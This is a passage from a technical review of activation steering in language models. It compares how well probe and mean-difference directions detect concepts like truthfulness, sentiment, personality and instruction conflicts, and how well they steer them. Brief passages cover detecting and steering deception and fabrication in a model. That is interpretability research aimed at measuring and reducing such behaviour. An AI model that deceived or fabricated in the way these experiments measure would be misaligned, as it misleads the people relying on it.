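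Steering with the vectors did change the length of the solutions and how often the model went back a step. Besides the possibility that the vectors merely record correctness, there may be no single change to the activation that makes the model more correct on every puzzle, since reaching 425 from one set of numbers requires different operations than reaching 610 from another. The failure of the optimised vectors favours this explanation, because Nwadike and colleagues searched for those vectors by their effect on the answer and did not require them to read correctness well.

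Luikham's direction from the response tokens may also partly record what the model has already written, because those tokens come after the model has begun to deceive. This might explain why the direction detected deception well but steered badly, though the experiment does not test this.

A more direct test would compare the suspected record with an earlier direction known to change the behaviour. If steering with the earlier direction changes both the text and the score along the later one, but steering with the later direction changes only its own score, the later direction is probably a record. The comparison would need several steering coefficients, since a single one might be too small to change the text.

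### Compensation by later layers

A direction might also fail because later layers undo part of the push. One limited form of this is built into many models. In Llama, each attention and feed-forward block first rescales its input to a standard length. Suppose an activation has length 40 and the added vector is perpendicular to it. After rescaling, the added vector's share of the total length is

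c / √(40² + c²),

where c is the length of the push. This is 0.71 for a push of 40 and 0.89 for a push of 80, so doubling the push raises its share by only about 26 per cent. The original activation's share falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Rescaling can therefore make a large coefficient less effective than expected and more damaging to the rest of the activation, but it hardly weakens a small push.

Later layers could also cancel a particular direction. For example, if layer 20 subtracted 90 per cent of any excess in coordinate 1 above its usual value, a push of 3.58 at layer 14 would shrink to 0.36 before it reached the layers after 20. This is a conjecture about why some trait directions fail. Shafran and Geva's results cannot confirm it or rule it out, because their Jacobian covers all the later layers together. Capacity would be low whether those layers did not respond to the push or one of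 them cancelled it.

Recording the activations at every layer after the push could show whether the later layers don't use it or cancel it. The researcher would run the model with and without steering and compare the scores along v, using the same fixed text because different words would also change the activations. If the later layers don't use the push, the difference in scores should stay about the same size, because each layer adds its output to a residual stream that still contains the push. If a layer cancels the push, the difference should shrink at that layer.

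## Experiments that compared separation with steering

Most comparisons of reading and steering test two or three directions per concept. Sadeghi and Becker tested 14, spaced in small steps from the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference, for both reading and steering. Their results show where in this range each works best. Other studies compare reading and steering on personality traits, conflicting instructions and exam questions.

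### A family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker produced their family of directions by varying λ, the constant that researchers add to the diagonal of the within-class covariance matrix Σ when they compute the discriminant:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), scaled to length 1,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small λ corrects for variation within the classes as the discriminant does, and a very large one gives the mean difference.

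They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because activation scale differs between models. At the layers they used, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

The two-coordinate model from the previous section shows what λ does. Its mean difference is (2, 1), and its within-class variances are 4 and 0.01, so τ is about 2. Only coordinate 1 affects the output.

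| λ | Direction | D-prime | Change in coordinate 1 from a push of length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001τ | (0.006, 1.000) | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| τ | (0.557, 0.830) | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10τ | (0.858, 0.514) | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.894, 0.447) | 1.25 | 3.6 |

As λ grows, the direction gets worse at separating examples and better at steering. Here the smallest λ separates best because we know the variances exactly. With real activations, researchers estimate Σ from too few examples, and a very small λ fits the errors in that estimate, so an intermediate λ separates best.

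### Reading and steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at one layer a little under halfway through the model. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, computing the directions from half the questions and testing them on the other half. For sentiment, they used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews, also split in half.

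For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. The model did not write free text in either test.

They compared all directions at the same KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. They set that level by adding the mean difference, scaled to 10 per cent of the activation's length (1 per cent in Gemma), and measuring the resulting divergence, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and concept. A divergence of 0.002 is very small, about the same as changing the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 53 and 47 per cent.

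In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best at larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. In Llama, the mean difference raised the log-likelihood margin by 0.33, which makes the correct answer about 39 per cent more likely relative to the most likely incorrect answer. The direction at λ = τ raised the margin by 0.07, or about 7 per cent. Either change may leave the model's most likely answer the same.

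For sentiment, the best probe had 99 to 111 per cent of the mean difference's effect. Directions between the probe and the mean difference had larger effects. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best of these directions on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where its effect was 27 to 56 per cent larger than the mean difference's. For truthfulness, no intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference.

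Selecting directions by separation can be misleading. In Gemma, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, not far above chance, but adding it still changed both outcome measures in the intended direction.

### Why the truthfulness probe steered weakly

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation, that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Under that assumption, a direction's effect relative to the mean difference should be

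relative effect ≈ (relative length of the push) × (cosine similarity with the mean difference).

The directions that separated best had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They also changed neutral text less than the mean difference did, so the steering vector could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long within the same limit on side effects. For a cosine similarity of 0.3 and a vector 1.4 times as long, the predicted effect is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 times that of the mean difference.

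This formula predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, but was less accurate about the size of the effect. For truthfulness at λ = τ, it predicted 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Gemma, but the measured values were 0.21 and 0.64. Gemma's mean difference seems to have a large component that neither helps detect the trait nor steers the model. That component lowers every other direction's cosine with the mean difference, so the formula underestimates how well those directions steer.

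### The matched-text control

In the main experiment, the probe and the steering test used different texts. The sentiment probe's texts were the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. The truthfulness steering prompt began with an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. A direction might therefore have steered weakly because it came from a different kind of text than the steering prompt.

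Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matching texts. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, original texts | Effect, original texts | Effect, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
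| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In all six cases, the best steering directions were again closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. For sentiment, the advantage of an intermediate direction over the mean difference disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31 per cent in Qwen.

They conclude that sentiment looked like an exception mainly because the texts were unmatched. The low values in the last column, including the 0.22, make this seem more certain than it is, because they are for the direction at λ = τ, which was no longer the best sentiment probe once the texts were matched. In Llama, the best probe was at 32τ, fairly close to the best steering directions at 100τ to 316τ.

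For truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at τ steered 30 per cent more strongly than the mean difference, but this was mainly because removing the instruction had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. A small change to the prompt can therefore reverse which of two directions steers more strongly.

### Reading and steering at different depths

Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions instead of 14. Directions closer to the mean difference tended to steer better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

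The layers with good separation were not always the ones where steering worked well. The table gives the AUROC of the best direction and the steering effect of the mean difference at five of Llama's layers.

| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
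| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From layer 10 to layer 28, the AUROC for truthfulness barely changed, but the steering effect fell by about 98 per cent. The side-effect limit doesn't explain the fall, because it was set separately for each layer and was looser at layer 28. The late layers may still contain information about truth after the model has finished using it. Steering sentiment worked well at the same late layers, so the best layer for one concept can be a poor choice for another.

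Reading also transferred between models better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps to transfer mean differences from one model to another. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference. In nine of 12 cases, transferred probes kept a larger share of their d-prime. Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which were fitted to neutral text and worked less well on text about the two concepts.

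### A probe that changed written answers

Sadeghi and Becker measured the models' written answers for a third concept, which they call "unknown". They asked 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one main answer and five sampled answers to each question. A question counted as unknown to a model if none of its six answers was correct.

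The best probes for this concept had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. The table shows how much steering increased "I don't know" answers on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, with no more than two of the five samples repeating the wrong answer. All three directions had the same side effect on neutral text.

| Model | Mean difference | Best probe | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 points | +32 points | +7 points |
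| Qwen | +30 points | +28 points | +9 points |
| Gemma | +18 points | +18 points | +1 point |

In this experiment, a direction that separates the examples well also steers well, and clearly better than a random one. The gap may be small because cross-validation had chosen probes between 3τ and 32τ, which are closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were.

The direction probably represents a tendency to decline questions more than a lack of knowledge, because the models had already declined to answer 68 to 92 per cent of the questions in the "unknown" class. The contrast was therefore largely between declining and answering correctly.

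### Conflicting instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* also tested a discriminant, along with directions from logistic regression, in an experiment on conflicting instructions. The system prompt gave one instruction, such as to respond in JSON, and the user gave an incompatible one, such as to respond in plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of these conflicts.

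The researchers used the model's activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction it would follow. At its best layer, the discriminant had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, logistic regression 0.92 and the mean difference 0.81. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the two prompts reached 0.80. The mean difference was therefore barely more accurate than a description of the prompt, while the discriminant clearly used information beyond that description.

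The researchers call the discriminant in this study "IID mass-mean", but it is different from the mean difference, which is also known as "mass-mean". The discriminant separated best but steered badly. The mean difference separated worst, and the researchers did not steer with it.

They tested steering at layer 12 on four kinds of conflict, with 768 responses for each setting. They measured the share of responses that followed the system prompt, after excluding broken text.

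| Direction | Coefficient | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.132 |
| Discriminant | Not stated | 0.156 |
| Logistic regression on one kind of conflict | 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four logistic directions | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic directions | 7 | 0.530 |

The discriminant separated the four kinds of conflict best at layer 12, but adding it hardly changed the responses. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results. To compute the discriminant, the researchers had added only 0.000001 to the diagonal. If Llama's within-class variance was near the 0.01 that Sadeghi and Becker found two layers later, this corresponds to λ = 0.0001τ. In the truthfulness experiment, directions computed with λ below about 0.1τ had almost no steering effect.

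The average of the logistic directions shows that directions from trained probes can steer. One possible reason that averaging helped is that each probe combined a shared component with others specific to one kind of conflict. Suppose four probes each have a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction, and their other components are perpendicular to one another. Their average then has a cosine of

0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/4) = 0.76

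with the shared direction. This can't be the whole explanation, though. A single logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of conflict with the largest differences between classes, which dominated the joint probe.

With 768 responses, the gain from 0.132 to 0.530 is far too large to be due to chance, although choosing the best coefficient on the same prompts may have inflated it slightly. The researchers tested each kind of conflict twice, swapping the roles of the two instructions, and steering had almost no effect in two of the eight resulting cases. They did not test a mean difference or random directions, so the experiment does not establish that averaged probes steer better than a mean difference.

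Some of the apparent successes were scoring errors. One setting of the joint probe seemed to raise compliance to 0.276, but 98.3 per cent of its responses were repetition loops. In another case, the system prompt required the present tense, but the steered model wrote in the future tense. The automatic check counted this as success because the text contained few past-tense verbs.

Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction also came from logistic regression and steered well, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was very close to the mean difference. A trained probe is most likely to steer poorly when its direction is far from the mean difference, but the instruction conflicts were an exception. The logistic regression and mean-difference directions were nearly perpendicular there, with an average cosine of 0.07 across layers.

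### AxBench and the personality studies

Wu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, AxBench, had already compared detection with steering for many methods. According to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the mean difference detected concepts best in Gemma 2 models, but prompting steered better than any method that changed activations.

The mean difference came first for detection in AxBench and last in the two experiments above. AxBench scores a text by its highest-scoring token, while Sadeghi and Becker used only the last token. When they applied the AxBench rule to their own directions, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. This shows that a ranking of detectors depends on how one turns a text into a single score, but not that the AxBench rule is worse in general, because they had computed their directions from last tokens.

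*The Steerable Self* compared methods on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. The researchers steered small Llama models towards high and low levels of each trait. Adding the mean difference raised a judge's average scores by about 25 per cent at the best layer. Steering with probes had no reliable effect. The best layers were the same for both methods, so the choice of layer alone is unlikely to explain why probes failed.

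Removing a direction had no reliable effect either. Since adding the mean difference did work, this suggests that the direction can produce the trait but the models can also express the trait without it. A 25 per cent rise may be modest or large in practice, since it could mean a move from 2 to 2.5 on a five-point scale or from 60 to 75 on a 100-point one.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found Big Five information in a model's activations, but the effect of steering depended strongly on the prompt. When a prompt described a personality explicitly, the model followed the description rather than the vector. In some settings, such as customer service, neither prompting nor steering had much effect. The researchers point out that each vector averages over many questionnaire items and characters. A trait such as extraversion covers both talkativeness and a taste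 for excitement, so an averaged vector may represent neither well.

These results limit what a single steering test can show. A vector for agreeableness might work in casual conversation but fail in a customer-service role, where the model already writes in a fixed polite style, so testing it in only one of these settings would be misleading.

Luikham's work on deception remains the clearest trait experiment that reports both a separation score and a judged effect on open-ended text. The token position that was better for detecting deception was worse for steering.

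### Trying to make answers correct

In several experiments, researchers tried to improve a model's accuracy by steering it along a direction that predicts whether its answer is right. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with medical exam questions, focusing on "overthinking" errors, which are wrong answers to questions the model answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

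A probe separated overthinking from other errors only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.672. Its accuracy was 71.6 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for always choosing the more common label. The study's abstract describes 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy was 62.3 per cent because the probe found only about a third of the overthinking errors. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, had an accuracy of 81.5 per cent.

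In the same study, the effect of removing directions from the activations almost disappeared on held-out data. A classifier sorted errors into three types with 51.4 per cent accuracy. Removing three directions cut this to 25.8 per cent, below the 33.3 per cent expected by chance, while removing random directions had no effect. When the three directions were computed on one part of the data and tested on another, removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The larger drop was therefore not reliable evidence that the three directions held all the relevant information.

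For steering, the study tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy on 1,273 questions |
|---|---|
| Mean difference for the detected type of error | −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4) |
| Probe with 81.5 per cent accuracy | +1.5 points, not significant |
| The same probe with a larger coefficient | −3.8 points |
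| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 points |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 points |
| Removing random directions (average of ten) | +0.3 points |

In the three settings where full responses were examined, steering changed between 38 and 56 per cent of the answers, and it generally spoiled more than it corrected. The same code also steered refusals successfully, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation.

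The study argues that if steering raised accuracy by 2.5 points, the probability of 29 null results would be below 10⁻¹⁵. This calculation assumes the tests were independent, but they used the same questions and closely related vectors. It is safer to rely on the confidence interval for a single test, which in the first row makes a gain of more than about 2.4 points unlikely.

The overthinking direction was also far from specific, since about 88 per cent of it lay along a general direction from incorrect to correct answers. The study suggests that this direction overlaps with the computation the model needs to answer at all, which would explain why adding it and removing it both did harm. A small neural network that computed a different change for each activation did slightly better. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points.

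Another probe was still useful for predicting whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions. When the study withheld the 40 per cent of answers that this probe scored as least likely to be correct, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar result for Ouro, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about a logic problem predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's confidence in its own tokens had an AUROC of only 0.515.

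Kirin then tried to make the model succeed more often, using directions from earlier probes on the same model, so 0.758 is not their separation score. He chose the direction in seven ways:

- the weights of a probe
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe's direction, rescaled to suit the size of the activations
- the direction in which a probe's score rises fastest
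- a small trained component based on a classifier
- a component trained to raise the logit of the correct answer
- a component trained by rewarding correct answers

None of the vectors consistently increased success on held-out questions. The last one raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. With 12 tasks and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a useful improvement. Kirin checked that the vectors reached the later layers and changed the output, which makes a coding error less likely.

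Correctness may be a poor target for a fixed vector because each question requires a different change to the answer, as Nwadike and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles suggested. The PopQA experiment supports this. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline many more questions, and declining takes much the same words every time. On questions where a correct answer had appeared among the samples, the same steering corrected only 3 to 11 per cent of the errors, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for a random direction.

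Steering can fail even when separation is strong. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites work by Basu and colleagues (2026) on medical triage, where activations identified hazards with an AUROC of 0.98 but four ways of intervening failed to make use of that information. Galeone and colleagues' mean difference for invented names also separated perfectly but steered the wrong way.

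### Results by type of target

Even within one study, researchers often measure separation with one vector and steer with another. The table therefore states whether they used the same vector for both. If they did not, a failure to steer is only weak evidence about the vector whose separation they measured.

| Target | Study | Separation | Steering result | Same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traits** | | | | |
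| Deception, response tokens | Luikham | Balanced accuracy 0.93 | Subtracting it increased fabrication | No, probe and mean difference |
| Deception, last prompt token | Luikham | AUROC 0.604 | Subtracting it reduced deception | No, probe and mean difference |
| Big Five, mean difference | *The Steerable Self* | Not reported | Judge scores rose about 25% | – |
| Big Five, probe | *The Steerable Self* | Not reported | No reliable change | – |
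| **Truth and correctness** | | | | |
| Truthfulness, λ = τ | Sadeghi and Becker | AUROC 0.96–0.97 | 21–64% of the mean difference's effect | Yes |
| Truthfulness, mean difference in Gemma | Sadeghi and Becker | AUROC 0.596 | Log-likelihood margin rose by 0.56 | Yes |
| Overthinking or correct | *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | Accuracy 81.5% | No significant gain | Yes |
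| Success on logic problems | Kirin | AUROC 0.758 | No consistent change | No, earlier probes |
| **Tone, format and declining to answer** | | | | |
| Sentiment, best probe | Sadeghi and Becker | AUROC 0.97–0.98 | 99–111% of the mean difference's effect, unmatched texts | Yes |
| "Unknown", best probe | Sadeghi and Becker | AUROC 0.92–0.95 | "I don't know" rose by 18–32 points on unsure errors | Yes |
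| Conflicting instructions, discriminant | *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Balanced accuracy 0.97 | Compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.156 | Same formula, different layer |
| Conflicting instructions, average of probes | *How Language Models Choose Sides* | Not reported | Compliance rose from 0.132 to 0.530 | – |

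## Choosing among candidates and finding the cause of a failed test

Steering tests are slow, so researchers would like to predict from the stored activations which candidate directions will steer the model. Across many datasets, how well a direction separates the activations from the contrasting prompts predicts steering fairly well on average, although some directions that separate them perfectly fail to steer.

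### How well separation predicts steering

How well a mean difference steers depends heavily on the dataset. Tan and colleagues found that the steerability slope, the change in logit difference per unit of coefficient, was high for some of their 40 datasets and close to zero for others. Datasets that steered well in Llama 2 7B usually steered well in Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.769 (1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones). They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset includes both a trait and one way of writing scenarios for it, so a low slope may mean that the trait is hard to steer or that the scenarios are poor.

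Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes datasets on which steering works well. They used 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2 7B, with 250 pairs for extraction and 500 questions for testing. Steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction overall, ranging from 3 per cent on the best dataset to 50 per cent, no better than chance, on the worst.

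Two measurements on the extraction data predicted both the size of the effect and the share of wrong-way answers. One was d-prime along the mean difference. The other was agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference dᵢ and the mean difference v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v).

In the earlier example with three pairs, the differences were (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and v was (2, 1). The cosines are 0.60, 1.00 and 0.87, so the agreement, which is their mean, is 0.82. On the datasets where steering worked worst, some differences were nearly perpendicular to v, and the two classes overlapped along it. Braun and colleagues show these relationships in graphs but give no correlation coefficients.

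Bhattarai and Alhanai reported coefficients from tests on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. At every layer, they computed the mean difference and several separation measures on half of each dataset, then measured the steerability slope on the other half. The best overall predictor of the slope was the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes.

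| Measure on the extraction data | Correlation with the slope, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Agreement among pair differences | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes) | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many dimensions the pair differences occupy) | 0.16 to 0.39 |

Across all six models, the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and the slope was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for 58 per cent (0.76 squared) of the variation in slopes. If both quantities follow bell curves, then for two random combinations of dataset and layer, the one with the higher ratio would also have the higher slope about 77 per cent of the time.

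Choosing a layer for one trait is harder. When Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset, the rank correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.72 when they controlled for the layer. With a rank correlation of 0.56, one would pick the better of two layers about 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary correlation was 0.74 in both cases, perhaps because a few layers with extreme values raised it.

Some of the correlation may come from the size of the push. Bhattarai and Alhanai added each mean difference at its original length, so a coefficient of 1 gave a larger push where the class averages were further apart. The signal-to-noise ratio also rises with that distance. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since on the personality datasets the squared length correlated with the slope at only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the ratio. But activations differ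 in scale between layers, and the ratio divides by their variance, so it measures the relative size of the push better than length does. Comparing the vectors at the same KL divergence on neutral text would show how much of the correlation remains.

### What the synthetic test explains

Bhattarai and Alhanai also asked why separation predicts steering, using artificial activations for which they knew the true direction. Each activation was a weighted sum of the true direction and 20 to 120 background directions. The weight on the true direction was higher on average in one class, and the background weights followed the same distribution in both classes. They drew 400 pairs for each setting, computed the mean difference and measured its cosine similarity with the true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine. They suggest that a high ratio predicts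 good steering because it indicates that the mean difference closely matches the true direction.

In this setup, some correlation of this kind follows from the algebra. Let s be the true difference between the class averages, V the total variance within each class and n the number of examples per class. Sampling noise adds about 2V/n to the squared length of the mean difference, so

SNR ≈ (‖s‖² + 2V/n) / 2V,

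and the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction is about

√(‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + 2V/n)) = √(1 − 1/(n × SNR)).

With n = 400, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of 0.71, and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97. The ratio tracks the cosine because sampling noise is the main source of error.

In real datasets of this size, a confound is probably a bigger problem than sampling noise. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99. A confound can raise the ratio while turning the mean difference away from the trait, and the synthetic data excluded confounds by design. The synthetic test therefore supports using the ratio to detect too few scenarios, but not to detect bad ones.

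### Why perfect separators can still fail

These correlations are consistent with the failures in the previous section because the two kinds of study measured different things. The correlations concern the distance between the classes along the mean difference, relative to their spread. Many of the perfect or near-perfect scores came from fitted probes, which can separate two classes well even when they overlap along the mean difference. A figure in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows such a case. There, a low d-prime along the mean difference would be a sign that a vector from the dataset may steer badly.

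In the multiple-choice pairs behind these correlations, little besides the trait separates the classes. Opposed system prompts introduce many more differences, so a high d-prime is weaker evidence there. Neither Braun and colleagues nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether separation predicts steering with opposed system prompts.

Both studies also used a narrow measure of success, the logit difference between two answers. This can give a different result from written text, as it did for the published Llama 2 sycophancy direction. The correlation is therefore probably lower than 0.76 for a sycophancy direction that is extracted from opposed prompts and tested on open answers.

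### The logit lens as a predictor

In the studies above, separation measures how activations differ, but not how that difference affects the output layer's result. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a predictor based on the output layer. It uses the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The model's last step rescales the activation and multiplies it by W, the matrix with one row per token. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

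For a set of N prompts, each with one correct next token tᵢ, the score at layer ℓ is the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit:

A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ [the highest entry of W · Norm(hᵢ at layer ℓ) is tᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. For "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France". If the correct token comes first for 200 of 564 such prompts, A is 0.35. There is nothing to train, so the score can't benefit from fitting noise as a probe's can.

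Billa also trains a small neural network to adjust the activation before the output layer. Comparing the two scores gives three regimes.

| Score with the small network | Logit-lens score A | Billa's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The layer does not yet represent the concept, and no steering method will work there |
| High | Low | The layer represents the concept in a form the output layer cannot read, and mean differences will fail |
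| High | High | Mean differences will work |

For sums such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma 2 2B, the small network gave the correct answer for 88 per cent of prompts at layer 18, while the logit lens gave it for none. At layer 23, the network scored 89 per cent and the logit lens 69 per cent, and steering worked. The first two rows of the table go further than the evidence. Billa steered only with mean differences, so the statements about other methods are predictions. Steering also adds to the activation, so a vector could introduce a concept that the layer does not yet represent.

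To test whether A predicts which concepts steer, Billa built 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, and had usable steering results for 24 of them. The steering vector was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. The outcome was the largest rise in the first answer's probability at any layer, when steering prompts whose correct answer was the second. Some of the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

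| Answers | Highest A at any layer | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Loud or quiet | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Ancient or modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The rank correlation between the two columns across families was 0.86 in Gemma and ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across all five models. Many families had values near zero in both columns, which raises the correlation. Among families with A above 0.1, it was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three, though each model had only 9 to 14 such families. In Gemma, steering raised the probability by at most 0.008 when A was below 0.05, and by 0.006 to 0.198 when A was above 0.1. A low score is therefore good evidence that a mean difference will fail on this kind of task, but a high score is little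 help in predicting how well it will work.

The prediction also depended on carefully matching the families. The correlation was only 0.18 when they differed in the number of possible answers and the form of the prompts. Some of Billa's individual values are also doubtful. For example, the rise for "he" or "she" is 0.012 in the text but 0.151 in a table.

The exception for "even or odd" led to a second check, which applies the output layer to the steering vector to show which tokens the vector promotes. The vector for Europe or Asia ranked its target token third in the whole vocabulary. The vector for even or odd ranked its target below 13,000th, which explains why adding it did almost nothing. The target token's logit in this check had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect in three models.

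### The logit lens compared with trained probes

Billa also used A to choose the layer for steering. The table compares this rule with three others in Gemma 2 2B, on the three tasks with enough data to train a probe. Each figure is the increase in the target token's probability.

| Task | Best layer, found by testing all 26 | Highest A, final layer excluded | Second-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
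|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

A trained probe's accuracy was above 93 per cent at every layer, including layer 0, so it was a poor guide to where steering works. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy worked reasonably well for arithmetic, but for sequences it led to a layer where steering had almost no effect.

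The logit lens identified the best layer in all three cases, but always using the second-to-last layer would have worked almost as well. The final layer had to be excluded because the logit lens otherwise picked it for geography, and steering at that layer had only 0.1 per cent of the best layer's effect.

The preference for late layers may come from the task, since the outcome was the probability of the next token. A trait such as sycophancy develops over many tokens, and steering in the middle layers can affect how the model interprets the user's claim. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, steering for truthfulness worked best in Llama's middle layers, so a rule that always favours late layers would have failed there.

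The formula for A requires a single correct token, so it doesn't apply directly to most traits. A request for feedback on a novel, for example, has no such token. Billa suggests adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that fit the concept, but did not test this systematically. In a demonstration with refusals, steering did change whole answers, but the study predicted the effect from how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, not from the logit-lens score. Across eight layers of a small Llama model, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. For longer answers, the study therefore supports using separation more than it supports using the logit lens.

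### Rules for choosing a candidate

The traitinterp toolkit ranks candidates by their steering results. If there are none, it uses separation on a different dataset, or, if that is missing too, separation on held-out examples from the original dataset. This order puts the strongest evidence first, but a candidate chosen by separation alone still needs a steering test.

Another option is to use one layer per model for every trait. Tan and colleagues tested all layers on their validation data and found that the best layer was much the same across many datasets, so they fixed layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen. This saves work when testing many similar traits. It is less safe for a new kind of trait, because in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment steering worked best at quite different depths for truthfulness and sentiment.

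The best layer may also vary between prompts. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, combined a fixed layer with one chosen for each prompt. To find the fixed layer, they added a very small push at each layer on neutral prompts and measured three things:

- the distance between the next-token probabilities with and without the push
- the KL divergence between them
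- how often the most likely token changed

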